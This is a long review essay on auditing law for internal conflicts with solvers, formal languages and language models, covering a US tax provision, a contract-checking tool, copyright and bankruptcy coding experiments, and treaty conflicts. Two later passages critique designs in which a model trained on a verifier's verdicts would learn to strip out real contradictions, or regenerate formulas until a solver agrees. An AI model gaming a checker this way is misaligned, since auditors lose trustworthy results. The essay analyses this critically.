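This seems right for software that calculates people's tax. For an audit, it means keeping two versions of the rules, one with the contradiction left in for the solver to find and one with the official resolution for everyday use. Marks also notes that a new, self-contained bill is fairly easy to write in Catala, but most tax bills change a few words of existing law, so drafters would first need code for every provision those words affect.

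### The claim of autonomous detection

Yadamsuren and colleagues tested whether language models could help find the section 121 conflict. They first gave GPT-4o the section and asked it to isolate any inconsistencies, but it missed the conflict. They then told it that two rules in the section both apply in a particular situation and sometimes give different outcomes, and it picked the wrong pair. It succeeded only with the third prompt, in which they quoted the phrase "whichever is applicable" and said it seemed to contain an inconsistency.

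The researchers repeated the three prompts with the statute's rules attached as code in Prolog, a logic programming language. Again only the third prompt succeeded, and this time the answer left out subsection (b)(2)(B), which is half of the conflict.

The scoring may have been too strict. With the Prolog rules attached, one answer to the first prompt said that the statute is unclear about how the reduction in (c) interacts with the formula for joint filers in (b)(2)(B). The evaluator marked this as a failure, though Marks describes Lawsky's problem in nearly the same words. One person did all the scoring and each prompt ran once, so the one-in-three result is not a reliable measure of GPT-4o, let alone of the newer models that have since overtaken it.

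In the second half of the study, a Prolog program did the detecting. GPT-4o had written the first version, and the researchers then had GPT-5 compare it with Lawsky's published code. The comparison exposed four errors:

- The program contained only the reading with separate limits, so it had nothing to compare.
- It reduced the limit according to the period of use alone, ignoring shorter periods of ownership or time since an earlier exclusion.
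- It reduced the exclusion for anyone who moved for a new job, including people who had met the two-year test.
- It let one spouse's history satisfy the requirements for both.

The corrected program reproduced the $375,000 and $250,000 results. The researchers then used Prolog's own constraint solver to choose the periods, and it found a couple who met every requirement except that one of them had used the exclusion on another sale 23 months earlier. Their limit was $489,583 on one reading and $479,167 on the other. When the program varied the gap between the sales from 1 to 36 months, the two readings gave different limits for gaps of up to 23 months and the same limit from 24 months on.

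The evidence supports a much smaller claim than Yadamsuren and colleagues make when they describe this as autonomous detection and conclude that the inconsistencies come from the statute's logic, not their programming. They knew about the conflict beforehand, and the program could find it only after they had coded in both readings. The results then follow from the formulas. If one spouse qualifies fully and the other has *m* months, the separate limits total $250,000 + $250,000 × *m*/24 and the joint limit is $500,000 × *m*/24. The difference is $250,000 × (1 − *m*/24), which is zero at 24 months and positive below it.

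They also checked the program against Lawsky's Z3 model and found the same pattern of agreements and differences. That shows they copied the model accurately, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Lawsky's code had guided the corrections. The solver did supply exact facts and amounts for a conflict that a person had already noticed.

The couple in the test case come from a worked example, with the same wedding and sale dates, in the Treasury regulation that settled the question. The regulation, as reproduced in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, gives the answer as $375,000, consistent with the general rule in eCFR's *§ 1.121-2 Limitations*. Both apply to sales from December 24, 2002, though taxpayers could elect to apply the general rule to some earlier sales. An audit of the law as it stood in January 2000, when the couple sold, could therefore fairly report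 the conflict.

The Prolog program also departed from the statute. Yadamsuren and colleagues attribute to section 121 a rule that reduces the limit in proportion to the shortest of three periods: how long the taxpayer owned the home, how long she lived in it, and how long ago she last claimed the exclusion. That rule is in the regulation. The statute compares only two periods, because it treats the time a home was "owned and used" as one.

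The difference can matter when someone owns a home and lives in it at different times. Suppose a tenant lives in a flat for a year, buys it, moves out and rents it to someone else for a year, then sells because of a new job. She used it for 12 months and owned it for 12 months, so her fraction is 12/24 under the regulation's formula, but it could be zero on a literal reading of the statute. So the program included one part of the regulation and left out the part that resolves the conflict.

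### Days, months and years

Lawsky's Z3 model also varies the unit of time, which the statute leaves open. In one test that counted days and used the longer of the spouses' periods, the two readings gave limits of $251,027 and $251,370. Those amounts fit a couple in which one spouse has 366 days and the other has 367, and that one-day difference accounts for the gap of about $343.

Leap years can make a far bigger difference. A person who buys a home on March 1, 2023 and sells it on February 28, 2025 has owned it for 730 days, because February 2024 had an extra day. If a year means 365 days, that is exactly two years. By the calendar, it is one day short, and the seller would lose the whole $250,000 exclusion unless they had a reason for selling such as a new job. A solver can find this case only if its formulas include a calendar. If the translator has written "two years = 730 days", the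 formulas contain only the first reading.

Sometimes the law lets people choose the unit. The regulation on reduced exclusions lets taxpayers count in days, out of 730, or in months, out of 24. For someone who owned and lived in a home from February 1 to May 1 in an ordinary year, the limit is $31,250 by months and $30,479 by days. From July 1 to October 1, it is still $31,250 by months but $31,507 by days. A solver comparing the two methods would report a difference in both cases, but neither is a conflict, because the taxpayer can choose the method that gives the higher limit.

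### A bakery that belongs to the bank

Contracts are easier to audit than statutes because the parties can put most of the relevant rules in one document. Khoja and colleagues built ContractCheck, a tool for share purchase agreements, which are contracts for the sale of a company. They chose this type of contract because it avoids references to statutory law as far as possible. A person translates each clause into a standard block of structured English, and the tool turns the blocks into formulas for the Z3 solver.

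The main example is an invented contract under German law. Eva sells Chris a pretzel bakery for €40,000, with payment and transfer due 28 days after they sign. But Eva has already transferred the bakery's shares to a bank as security for her debts, so the bank is the legal owner.

ContractCheck first checks whether each promise can be performed on its own. Let *d* be the day on which Eva transfers the bakery, with −1 meaning never. The contract requires that either *d* = −1, or *d* ≥ 28 and Eva owns the bakery. The solver adds that the bank owns the bakery and that *d* ≥ 0, and finds that the formulas cannot all be true together. The tool then shows the user the conflicting blocks, which a lawyer can check against the contract.

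ContractCheck's second check is whether the contract as a whole can run to an end. It can, because either side may withdraw if the other defaults. In the solver's example, Chris pays on day 28, never receives the bakery, and withdraws on day 29. ContractCheck has Z3 keep as many of the main promises as possible, so this is close to the best the parties can do. An auditor who ran only the second check would correctly conclude that the contract is consistent, even though Chris doesn't get the bakery in this example.

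The solver also found a problem with the deadlines. Eva guarantees that the bakery can make 10,000 pretzels a day. Chris has 14 days after the transfer date to complain if it can't, Eva then has 28 days to fix the problem, and after that she has 14 days to pay compensation. But all claims under the guarantee expire on day 70. If Chris complains on day 29, Eva can wait until day 71 to pay, when Chris can no longer enforce the claim.

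A small slip in a formula can hide such problems. In an earlier paper on the tool, *Formal Modeling and Analysis of Legal Contracts using ContractCheck*, Khoja, Kölbl and colleagues (2022) wrote the transfer rule with "if": *if* the transfer takes place on day 28 or later, Eva owns the bakery. They report that the solver found the contradiction, but the printed formula allows it to be avoided, because a transfer on day 5 makes the "if" part false and the whole rule true. The 2025 version rules this out by using "and" instead of "if".

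The researchers entered the bank's ownership as if it were a clause of the sale contract, though they acknowledge in the 2022 paper that it is part of the contract's context. Without it, ContractCheck would have reported that Eva could transfer the bakery. As with the Treasury regulation, the result depended on information from outside the main text, but here that information created the conflict instead of removing it.

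### How much law a solver has handled

These studies cover very little law. Lawsky worked on a single section of the tax code, as did Yadamsuren and colleagues. The bakery contract has seven claims, which the parties can perform or replace in 12 combinations. Khoja and colleagues also report that ContractCheck detected inconsistencies in a longer agreement from the legal literature, which they consider realistic in size and complexity.

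Computing time is probably not the main obstacle at this scale. Section 121 depends on three periods for each spouse, and if each can last from 1 to 60 months, there are almost 47 billion combinations. A solver can handle this many because it rules out whole ranges of values at once. Twenty phrases with two readings each would produce over a million versions of a statute, but the solver doesn't have to check them one by one. A translator can make each choice of reading another unknown, which the solver varies along with the facts.

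Someone still has to notice that the phrase has a second reading. Lawsky did that for section 121 by knowing the tax code well. In Vernie and Grabmair's experiment, nine models translated the same EU provisions, and their translations often differed. This suggests a way to find second readings without knowing the conflict in advance. An auditor could have several models translate a section separately, then use a solver to find facts on which their versions give different results. Many of those differences would be translation errors, so a lawyer would have to compare each one with the statute.

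## Checking that the formal version says what the statute says

A solver's answer applies only to the formulas it receives. Suppose the translator of the invoice rules leaves out the deletion rule's condition that a record must name a customer. The solver will report a conflict over a four-year-old invoice that names nobody, although the rules only require the business to keep it. If the translator instead writes "five years" where the deletion rule has three, the solver will correctly find no conflict in the formulas, and the audit will miss the real conflict in the rules.

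Faithfulness is the degree to which a formalisation gives the same results as the legal text. People are much more likely to notice a translation mistake that creates a conflict than one that hides one. A reviewer sees the false conflict and can compare the witness case with the two provisions. But a hidden conflict produces no report, so nobody looks at it unless someone checks the translation itself.

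### The part of a proof that people have to read

Mathematicians have the same problem on a much smaller scale. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, reports that dozens of people compiled it within a day and that several independently written programs confirmed it is valid. One of these programs took less than half an hour, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

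Those programs can't check whether the theorem is the one Riemann had in mind. People have to judge that by reading the formal statement, which is short. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the statement 16 months before the proof, and experts in number theory had vetted it. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Loeffler and Stoll's project had also proved a well-known theorem about prime numbers, which would probably have been difficult if their definitions had been wrong.

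Even a short statement needs careful reading. Alpöge's release also includes new statements about a family of related functions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-odd lines that a person has to read and shows that replacing "more than" with "at least" in two of the new statements would allow counterexamples.

In law, the proof is shorter than the formal statement of the rules. A solver needs only a few steps to show that the invoice rules conflict, and a reviewer can repeat them by hand. But the formal statement includes everything the translator writes, which for the British Nationality Act means about 500 rules. Someone has to compare each rule with the legal text, and lawyers may disagree about the correct translation.

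### Several people translate the same law

*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) describes an experiment in which two groups of four law students in Dhaka translated eight sections of Australia's Copyright Act into a logic that can express obligations, permissions and exceptions. The students first listed the basic terms, such as "copyright subsists in the work", and then combined them into rules. The researchers trained both groups and monitored their work on three sections. The groups translated the other five on their own.

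The researchers compared the results with an earlier experiment, in which three experienced coders translated most of the same sections. The coders first worked alone, then met to agree on a list of terms, and then separately translated further sections. The table shows how much the translations had in common, first as written and then after researchers matched different wordings by hand.

| Conditions | Terms, as written | Terms, matched | Rules, as written | Rules, matched |
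|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier experiment, working alone | 4% | 40% | 0% | 17% |
| Earlier experiment, after agreeing on terms | 58% | 85% | 1% | 39% |
| Dhaka, working alone | 47% | 58% | 18% | 38% |
| Dhaka, monitored | 89% | 98% | 87% | 97% |

The figures for rules as written overstate the disagreement between coders. One coder may write "if *A* or *B*, then *C*" while another writes separate rules for *A* and *B*. The two versions always give the same result, but a comparison of the text counts them as different.

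Other differences between coders matter more. In the earlier experiment, one coder treated "research or study" as a single condition and another split it in two. The split fits better with an Australian judgment that considered research and study separately. The act also lists matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use is fair. One of the three coders entered these as plain facts instead of obligations, so a solver searching for conflicting duties would miss them.

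The high agreement under monitoring is weak evidence that the formal versions match the statute, because the same researchers supervised both groups and may have led them to the same mistakes. The monitored sections may also have been easier than the others.

### Lawyers and programmers in pairs

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, tested whether translations of a statute into code were right. They asked 15 teams to each turn an excerpt of US bankruptcy law into a tool that tells people which of their debts will survive bankruptcy. Nine teams had one or two programmers, and six paired a programmer with a law student. The excerpt covered debts from fraud, family support payments, and student loans. Student loans survive unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship".

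Courts agree that each debt must be considered separately, so a person with both a fraud debt and a student loan needs advice on both. Only two of the 15 tools handled this correctly, one from a mixed pair and one from a team of programmers.

The programmers mostly went wrong by misreading the law. They spent a median of seven minutes researching it online, compared with 31 minutes for the law students. Several teams concluded that people could escape their fraud debts by taking out a student loan. One participant said this didn't seem right, but "that seems like what it's saying."

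In the mixed pairs, most mistakes arose when the law students passed on what they knew to the programmers. Their outlines or flowcharts often didn't specify what to do about someone with several debts, so the programmers had to guess. One flowchart ended as soon as the user reported a fraud debt. The programmers also tended to follow the written outline even when their partner asked aloud for a change. In half the pairs, the law student took no part in testing the tool.

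A lawyer did help with vague language. All six pairs recognised "undue hardship" as ambiguous, and none of the nine programmer teams did. Two of the programmer teams copied a definition from disability law that refers to employers. But five of the pairs then made the courts' tests stricter in order to code them. Many of the law students replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who were not in poverty. An audit of a tool built this way would compare other rules with a limit that Congress never enacted.

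In the pair that succeeded, the law student read passages from judgments aloud, asked how the program worked, and eventually wrote the instructions in a form close to code. Escher and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were students working for a few hours, so a professional team with more time might do better. Still, 13 teams failed on the part of the law that nobody disputes, and they did not notice their errors.

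### Reading the code beside the statute

Merigoux and colleagues found that French agencies separate the two jobs even further. Programmers in the IT department work from a written specification, often without ever looking at the statute. The researchers expect programmers using Catala to write the code beneath each paragraph of the statute while lawyers watch and review.

Seeing the text and the code together makes it easy to spot a wrong number or a missing "except". It helps less with conditions that the drafters put elsewhere, such as in a definition in another act, because the reviewer sees one paragraph at a time. The reviewer also needs to know how the programming language works. A lawyer who didn't know that Catala checks exceptions first would probably approve a heating allowance program that states the condition about young children only once. That program looks closer to the statute,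 but it wrongly pays childless couples in the mountains.

### Test cases

Another way to check a translation is to run it on cases with known answers. Libal and Steen (2019), in *The NAI Suite*, borrow the software engineering method of writing tests first. A lawyer describes scenarios and the result each should have, and someone then adjusts the formalisation until it gives all those results. Libal and Steen write that a machine could, in principle, do the adjusting.

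Their example is a Scottish act of 2016 that forbids adults to smoke in a private vehicle in a public place when a child is inside. It exempts a vehicle designed or adapted as living accommodation if it "is parked and is being used as living accommodation" at the time. In one test, an adult smokes in a car that is not in a public place and should not be liable to a fine. In another, the car is in a public place and was not designed as living accommodation, so the adult should be liable. After some trial and error, their formalisation passed every test, and they concluded that it was faithful to their interpretation.

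However, their interpretation leaves out the word "parked". The omission shows when they try the program on a client who was fined for smoking while driving his "home car" with his daughter beside him. The program can't reach a conclusion, so they ask the client whether he was using the vehicle as a home. Under the act, the answer makes no difference, because a vehicle being driven is not parked. Neither of the two tests above could reveal the mistake, since neither depends on parking. A lawyer who overlooks a condition when interpreting the law is likely to overlook it when writing the tests too.

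Official guidance and court judgments are better sources of tests because they are independent of the formalisation. But they mainly cover provisions that people have asked about or litigated. Testing against them can also hide the conflicts an audit is looking for. For example, the Treasury's worked example for section 121, the US tax rule on home sales, gives a limit of $375,000. The statute can also be read another way, and a translator who adjusts the code until it produces the Treasury's figure will discard that reading. An auditor should therefore run that test only on the version of the rules that includes the official resolution.

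A computer can generate hundreds of thousands of further test cases, as Heydari and Leowald suggest, but it can't supply the legally correct answers. Such tests will find cases for which the program gives no result or two results. If the program gives a single result that is wrong, someone who knows the law still has to notice.

### Translating back, or translating twice

Lawyers who can't read code can read a translation of it back into ordinary language. Libal and Steen describe an earlier method in which legal experts check such a translation. An expert who compared the translation with the Scottish act would have a good chance of noticing that "parked" was missing. But if a language model writes the translation, it may add the missing word from what it has learned about the act, and the expert will then approve a formula that still lacks the word.

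Sileno and Marino automated the comparison in their round-trip experiment by having a program score how closely the English text that came back matched the original. On a scale where 1 is the closest possible match, GPT-5 mini averaged 0.82 with one formal language and 0.64 with another. Such scores are hard to use as a check because a sentence missing one word still closely resembles the original, and the score doesn't show which word is missing.

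They also translated the first formal version back into English, made a second formal version from that English text, and compared the two. With ODRL, a standard notation for permissions and duties, GPT-5 mini's two versions always had the same structure, but only about half of their values were identical. Some of those differences may be harmless changes of wording, but the result shows that a matching structure is weak evidence of matching content. Even a perfect match would prove little, because if the first translation drops "parked", the English text and the second translation will probably lack it too.

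Using a solver to compare separate translations of a statute can reveal second readings, and it is also a more informative check on faithfulness. The solver ignores harmless differences, such as whether a coder wrote one rule or two. Heydari and Leowald cite a system outside law that reached 99% soundness by comparing redundant translations this way, meaning that the results it accepted were almost always right.

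A solver can compare the versions only if they use the same terms, and the copyright coders who worked alone had few terms in common. Coders can agree on terms in advance, but doing so also settles, before the comparison, questions such as whether "research or study" is one condition. The comparison can't reveal a mistake that every version contains. Several of Escher and colleagues' teams separately decided that a student loan cancels a fraud debt, so a solver comparing those teams' tools would have found no difference on that point. Language models also tend to share errors, so it would be sensible to have a lawyer write at least one version.

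### Heydari and Leowald's verifier

Heydari and Leowald want to automate most of this work. In their design, a language model drafts the translation in an extended version of Catala, and a small separate program, the verifier, accepts or rejects it. If the verifier rejects a draft, the model tries again with the error message.

The verifier checks that each operation applies to the right kind of value, which prevents errors such as adding a date to a sum of money. It looks for cases in which the program would give no result or conflicting results. It also uses a solver to test general constraints. For example, to check that nobody can owe a negative amount of tax, the solver searches for a taxpayer who does.

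Heydari and Leowald promise "provable correctness" for rules that amount to a calculation, but for rules that call for judgment they promise only that the argument covers every required step in the right order. One of their examples is the test for whether Congress may regulate an activity because of its effect on interstate commerce. The model must answer five questions, such as whether the activity is economic, with "supports", "opposes" or "neutral" and a written reason. The verifier checks that all five answers are there and in sequence, but it can't check whether they are right. The sequence comes from somebody's reading of the court decisions, so even the weaker guarantee depends on that reading being correct.

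The article is inconsistent about the translation. Heydari and Leowald write in their description of the design that the system doesn't assume the translation is correct, because the verifier checks it. In their section on limitations, they correctly concede that the program "might encode the wrong rule". Their example of a calculable rule is the German law on deadlines, where the verifier confirms that a deadline never falls before the event that triggers it, and that moving it to a working day never makes it earlier. A program that gave a client a month to respond when the law allows two weeks would pass both checks, and the verifier would also confirm that the program had added the month correctly.

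They answer two objections. One is that legal language is so open-textured that the verifier could handle only trivial questions. They reply that precedents settle doubtful cases over time. For example, the US Supreme Court has treated growing marijuana for personal medical use as economic activity, so later courts have to do the same. This holds when the facts closely match a decided case. But a footnote to their reply describes an appeals court that took an earlier decision to have settled that a dredge was not a vessel, and was reversed by the Supreme Court. A formalisation based on the earlier decision would have passed verification and given the wrong answer.

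The other objection is that the verifier will confirm a wrong conclusion if the translation is wrong. Heydari and Leowald accept this and propose to reduce the risk with examples from legal commentary, automatically generated tests, and code beside the statute. They argue that their design has strictly fewer problems than ordinary language models, which can also misread the law and can miscalculate and invent things as well. That would follow only if formalising the law introduced no new errors, but they cite a study of contract coverage in which unguided formalisation often did worse than asking the model directly. They also say they haven't tested their proposed design against existing systems.

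The design has another drawback for audits. Heydari and Leowald would train the model on the verifier's verdicts, and the verifier may check, among other things, that the program contains no conflicts. They say that a conflict error can indicate an ambiguity in the statute. But if training counts a conflict as a failure, a faithful translation of a contradictory statute will score lower than one that includes a priority rule not found in the statute. The model would learn to remove the contradictions that an auditor wants to find. To prevent this, the verifier would have to pass conflicts on to a lawyer instead of rejecting the draft.

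### Regenerating until the solver agrees

Hsia, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance*, built a working system with a similar feedback loop. They took 87 cases in which Taiwan's financial regulator had penalised a company. For each one, a language model translated the relevant law and the facts into formulas for the Z3 solver.

The system first checks whether the formulas for the law alone can all be true together. If they can't, the model revises them until they can. The system then adds the facts of the case and a line stating that there is no penalty. Since the regulator did impose a penalty, the solver should now return "unsatisfiable". If it doesn't, the model regenerates or adjusts the formulas until it does.

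This test is reasonable, because a formalisation that classifies a penalised company as compliant has probably left something out. But all 87 cases were violations, so many wrong formalisations would pass, including one that classifies every company as breaking the law. Cases in which the regulator investigated a company and found nothing wrong would help to expose that error. The final "unsatisfiable" result is also not evidence that a company broke the law, because the system keeps revising the formulas until it gets that result.

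Hsia and colleagues reviewed the generated code by hand, judged it correct in 75 of 87 cases (86.2%), and had the rest revised. In a later test, the system had to find changes to the facts that would avoid the penalty, or recognise that none existed. It scored 100%, compared with 33% for a language model without the solver. But the solver's own output served as the answer key, so a perfect score was almost guaranteed. The comparison shows that the language model's answers often differed from what the solver derived from the formulas, but not which answers were correct under the law.

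One of their examples shows what can go wrong. An insurer's capital was about 111% of the amount calculated from its risks, which put it in the third of four levels. The formulas require a company at that level to carry out an improvement plan and meet two other conditions, labelled "person removed" and "asset approved". The insurer had submitted a plan but not carried it out, and the system reported that carrying it out would be enough to restore compliance. But the listed facts don't cover the other two conditions, and the solver can assume any fact that the case leaves out. If the insurer had not met those conditions, it could follow the advice and still be in breach.

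For an audit, the first check is the most troublesome, because it treats any contradiction in the formulas as a translation error, so the model will remove a contradiction even if it is really in the law. The check will also miss rules that conflict only in certain cases. Suppose one provision puts an insurer with a given ratio in the second level and another puts it in the third. The formulas for the law can all be true together as long as no insurer has that ratio. Once the system adds an insurer that does, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", and the system treats this as a violation by the company. An auditor could check whether it is one by removing the line that rules out a penalty and running the solver again. If the formulas still can't all be true, the problem is in the rules or the recorded facts, and a lawyer should compare both with the original texts.

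## Conflicts between treaties

When two statutes conflict, a parliament can amend one of them, and until it does, a court can decide which one to apply. States have no common parliament, and *Article 30*, a chapter in a commentary on the law of treaties, notes that international law therefore lacks a comprehensive hierarchy. Governments add to the problem because they rarely have a fully coordinated international policy, and separate departments often negotiate treaties with different aims (Zapatero, 2025, *The unattainable logic of treaty antinomy*).

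For an audit, the biggest difference between treaties and domestic law is that a treaty binds only the states that have joined it. Two treaties can therefore conflict for Norway but not for Japan, or this year but not last year, even if neither text has changed.

### One treaty, many versions

The basic rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (official UK text in FCDO 1980). Under article 34, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a state that has not consented to them. The convention covers only treaties that states concluded after it came into force for them, but many of its rules also apply as customary law.

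A state can join a treaty with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes some provisions for that state. Under article 21 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the reservation changes those provisions between that state and each state that accepts it, in both directions. The other parties' duties to one another stay the same. A treaty with 100 parties has 4,950 pairs of parties (100 × 99 ÷ 2), and the terms may differ between pairs. To work out the terms for each pair, a program needs every reservation and objection with its date, because a state that raises no objection within twelve months generally counts as having accepted the reservation.

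Amendments have a similar effect, since under article 40 they do not bind a party that has not agreed to them. A state that joins after an amendment normally becomes a party to the amended treaty, and to the old version in its dealings with any party that never accepted the change. Two versions of a treaty may therefore be in force on the same day, whereas an audit of statutes can use one consolidated text for each date.

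Each version may also have several official texts. If states have authenticated a treaty in more than one language, article 33 gives each text equal authority unless the states have agreed otherwise. Interpreters presume that the texts mean the same thing. If a difference remains after ordinary interpretation, they adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's purpose.

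The International Court of Justice (ICJ) had to reconcile the English and French texts of its statute in the *LaGrand* case of 2001, when it decided whether states must obey its interim orders. The English text refers to measures that "ought to be taken", which sounds like advice, while the French text has "doivent être prises", or "must be taken". The court held that its orders are binding. A program working only from the English text might have classed them as recommendations and missed any conflict with them.

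### When do two treaties conflict?

The International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006) treats two norms as conflicting when both cover the facts ("valid"), both bind the states concerned ("applicable"), and they point to incompatible decisions, so that someone has to choose between them. The Commission is the UN body that drafted the Vienna Convention. Under its definition, software that looks for conflicts between treaties always has to check whether each norm binds the states concerned, a step that software for auditing statutes can often skip.

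Writers disagree about what makes norms incompatible, and *Reconceptualizing Norm Conflict in International Law* (Yip, 2024) compares the main definitions. In 1953, Wilfred Jenks held that two treaties are directly incompatible where a state "cannot simultaneously comply with its obligations under both treaties". Joost Pauwelyn, as quoted in *Conflict of treaty norms and subsequent agreements*, equates conflict with breach, but includes cases where one norm could lead to a breach of another but has not necessarily done so. If one norm is a permission, he calls the conflict potential until a state uses the permission. Erich Vranes holds that a permission to do something contradicts a prohibition on doing it.

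The definitions give different results for these two clauses:

- Environmental treaty: "A party may ban imports of timber from protected forests."
- Trade treaty: "No party shall ban imports of timber from another party."

A state can comply with both clauses by never banning timber, so they are not directly incompatible under Jenks's definition. Pauwelyn would see a potential conflict, which becomes a breach if the state imposes a ban. Under Vranes's definition, the clauses already conflict.

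Vranes (2006), in *The Definition of 'Norm Conflict' in International Law and Legal Theory*, gives a practical reason for the wider view. Lawyers apply priority rules only to conflicts. If the timber clauses don't count as a conflict, nobody can ask whether the environmental permission is the later or more specific norm and was meant to prevail, so the trade rule wins by default. Vranes prefers a test from Kelsen, under which two norms conflict if following or using one would violate the other. The point about priority rules strengthens the case for a wide definition in an audit. The audit should still record which kind of conflict it has found, because a state with no plans to ban timber can ignore this one.

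Yip objects that these definitions compare the wording of norms and ignore their context. For example, the law on when states may use force forbids aggression, while the law on how they must conduct a war requires even an unlawful occupying power to restore public order, which may require force. The wording of these norms conflicts even under the narrow definition, but lawyers almost never treat them as conflicting. An unlawful occupier breaks the ban on aggression even if it keeps order, and it also breaks the law on conducting war if it lets order collapse.

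Yip proposes instead that norms conflict when people experience them as incompatible in context. This test would be hard to check, because two reviewers could easily experience the same norms differently. The example is still a useful warning for anyone designing an audit. Like the rules on Ms Jones's late tax return, it combines a norm that forbids something with another that governs what to do once someone has done it anyway. A program that handles such rules badly would report conflicts throughout the law of war.

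### Which treaty prevails

Lawyers try to read the treaties as compatible before they apply any priority rule. Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention requires them to take account of other relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties. The ICJ relied on it in 2003 in a dispute over US attacks on Iranian oil platforms. A 1955 treaty between the two countries allowed measures to protect essential security interests, and the court interpreted that permission in light of the general law on the use of force.

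If the treaties remain incompatible, the result depends on which of these rules applies:

| Rule | When it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, art. 53 | A treaty conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it | The treaty is void |
| UN Charter, art. 103 | A treaty duty conflicts with a duty under the Charter | The Charter duty prevails |
| Vienna Convention, art. 30(2) | A treaty specifies that it is subject to another | The other treaty prevails |
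| Vienna Convention, art. 59 | All parties conclude a later treaty on the same subject, and either intend it to replace the earlier one or make it impossible to apply both | The earlier treaty ends |
| Vienna Convention, art. 30(3) | All parties to the earlier treaty join the later one, but the earlier treaty continues | The earlier treaty applies only where it is compatible |
| Vienna Convention, art. 30(4) | Some parties to the earlier treaty have not joined the later one | The result differs from one pair of states to another |

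Peremptory norms are rules that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no exceptions. The International Law Commission gives the bans on genocide, slavery and torture as examples. Under article 44, a treaty that is void under article 53 is void in its entirety, even if only one clause conflicts with a peremptory norm.

Article 103 of the United Nations Charter also gives priority to binding decisions of the Security Council, according to the International Law Commission. In 1992 Libya argued that a treaty on crimes against aircraft entitled it to try two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing in its own courts. The Council had required Libya to comply with requests to hand them over, and the International Court of Justice took the provisional view that the Council's decision prevailed. An audit of extradition treaties would therefore need to include the Council's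 resolutions in its corpus.

The Vienna Convention has no general rule that the more specific treaty prevails, but the International Law Commission regards that principle as generally accepted. When a general treaty follows a specialised one, the earlier treaty prevails under this principle, but the later one prevails under the Convention's article 30. Zapatero points out that no general rule determines which principle to apply. The Commission would decide from the context, so a program can report the conflict but can't resolve it.

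States can prevent some of these problems by adding a conflict clause, which sets out how a treaty relates to others. Software can probably use such clauses more easily than any other priority rule, because they put the ranking in writing. However, article 30(2) covers only clauses that give priority to the other treaty. If two treaties each have a clause giving it priority over the other, the clauses conflict.

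Article 30 applies only to treaties "relating to the same subject-matter", and the convention does not define that phrase. On the traditional view, as Yip describes it, two treaties qualify if they apply to the same facts. Yip would also require them to share a purpose. An extradition treaty and a human rights treaty would usually meet the traditional test but might fail Yip's.

### An extradition request

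Suppose a 1995 treaty requires State A to hand over to State B anyone B has charged with murder. In 2010, A and State C conclude a treaty that forbids sending anyone to a country where they could face execution. B has the death penalty and is not a party to it. In 2015, B asks A for a murder suspect and refuses to rule out execution.

Under article 30(4)(b), the treaty to which both states are parties governs their duties to each other. A must therefore hand over the suspect under its extradition treaty with B, but must refuse to under its death-penalty treaty with C. A can't use either treaty as an excuse for breaking the other, because B and C are each party to only one of them.

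Under article 30(5), A can be held responsible to C if it hands over the suspect and to B if it refuses. The International Law Commission concluded that no general rule determines which treaty a state in this position should carry out. A priority rule between statutes normally leaves a person with one duty, but under article 30 A still has both.

The result changes with the date:

| Date of B's request | A's duty to B | A's duty to C | Result for A |
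|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Hand over | None | No conflict |
| 2015 | Hand over | Do not hand over | Conflict |
| 2020, after B has joined the death-penalty treaty | Do not hand over | Do not hand over | No conflict |

By 2020, A and B are parties to both treaties, so the later treaty prevails between them if both cover the same subject matter. Neither B nor C has conflicting duties on any of these dates.

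An audit has to check each state on each date, because comparing only the two texts would give the same answer for every state and all three dates. For each state and date, it must find which treaties were in force and on what terms, what the state had to do under them, and to whom it owed each duty. It needs these facts before it can check whether a priority rule removes one of the duties.

Reservations can also change the answer. Suppose A had joined the death-penalty treaty with a reservation exempting its existing extradition treaties. A valid reservation would remove the 2015 conflict, whether C accepted it or objected but still let the treaty take effect between them. But article 19 bars reservations that are incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose, and C could argue that this one is. A reviewer would need to see the reservation, C's response and the argument about whether the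 reservation is valid.

In practice, the outcome may depend heavily on which court hears the case. The International Law Commission found few rulings on conflicts between successive treaties, but it cites one in which the European Court of Human Rights held that an earlier treaty between Latvia and Russia could not limit Latvia's duties under the European Convention on Human Rights. A court whose job is to enforce one treaty has an obvious reason to start from that treaty.

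### The Achmea dispute

In 1991 the Netherlands and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to protect investors. Article 8 allowed an investor from one country to take a dispute with the other's government to an arbitration tribunal. Slovakia took over the treaty when Czechoslovakia split up, and joined the EU on May 1, 2004. EU member states promise not to settle disputes about the EU treaties by any method those treaties do not provide. That promise is now in article 344 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

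Achmea, a Dutch insurer, began arbitration in 2008 after Slovakia restricted the profits of private health insurers, and in 2012 the tribunal awarded it €22.1 million. The tribunal had its legal seat in Frankfurt, so Slovakia asked the German courts to annul the award. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the arbitration clause, article 8 of the investment treaty between the Netherlands and Slovakia, was compatible with EU law. In March 2018 the EU court ruled that EU law does not allow clauses like it, because a tribunal might have to interpret EU law but could not refer questions to the EU court as a national court can. The German court then annulled the award.

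An audit dated April 30, 2004 should have found no conflict, because the EU treaties did not yet bind Slovakia. An audit a day later could have flagged article 8 and the EU rule on disputes, although neither text had changed. A suitable witness case would have been a Dutch insurer suing Slovakia before a tribunal that has to decide a point of EU law. By 2018, member states had nearly 200 investment treaties with one another, many with similar clauses, so a simple search for similar wording could have found many of the other clauses.

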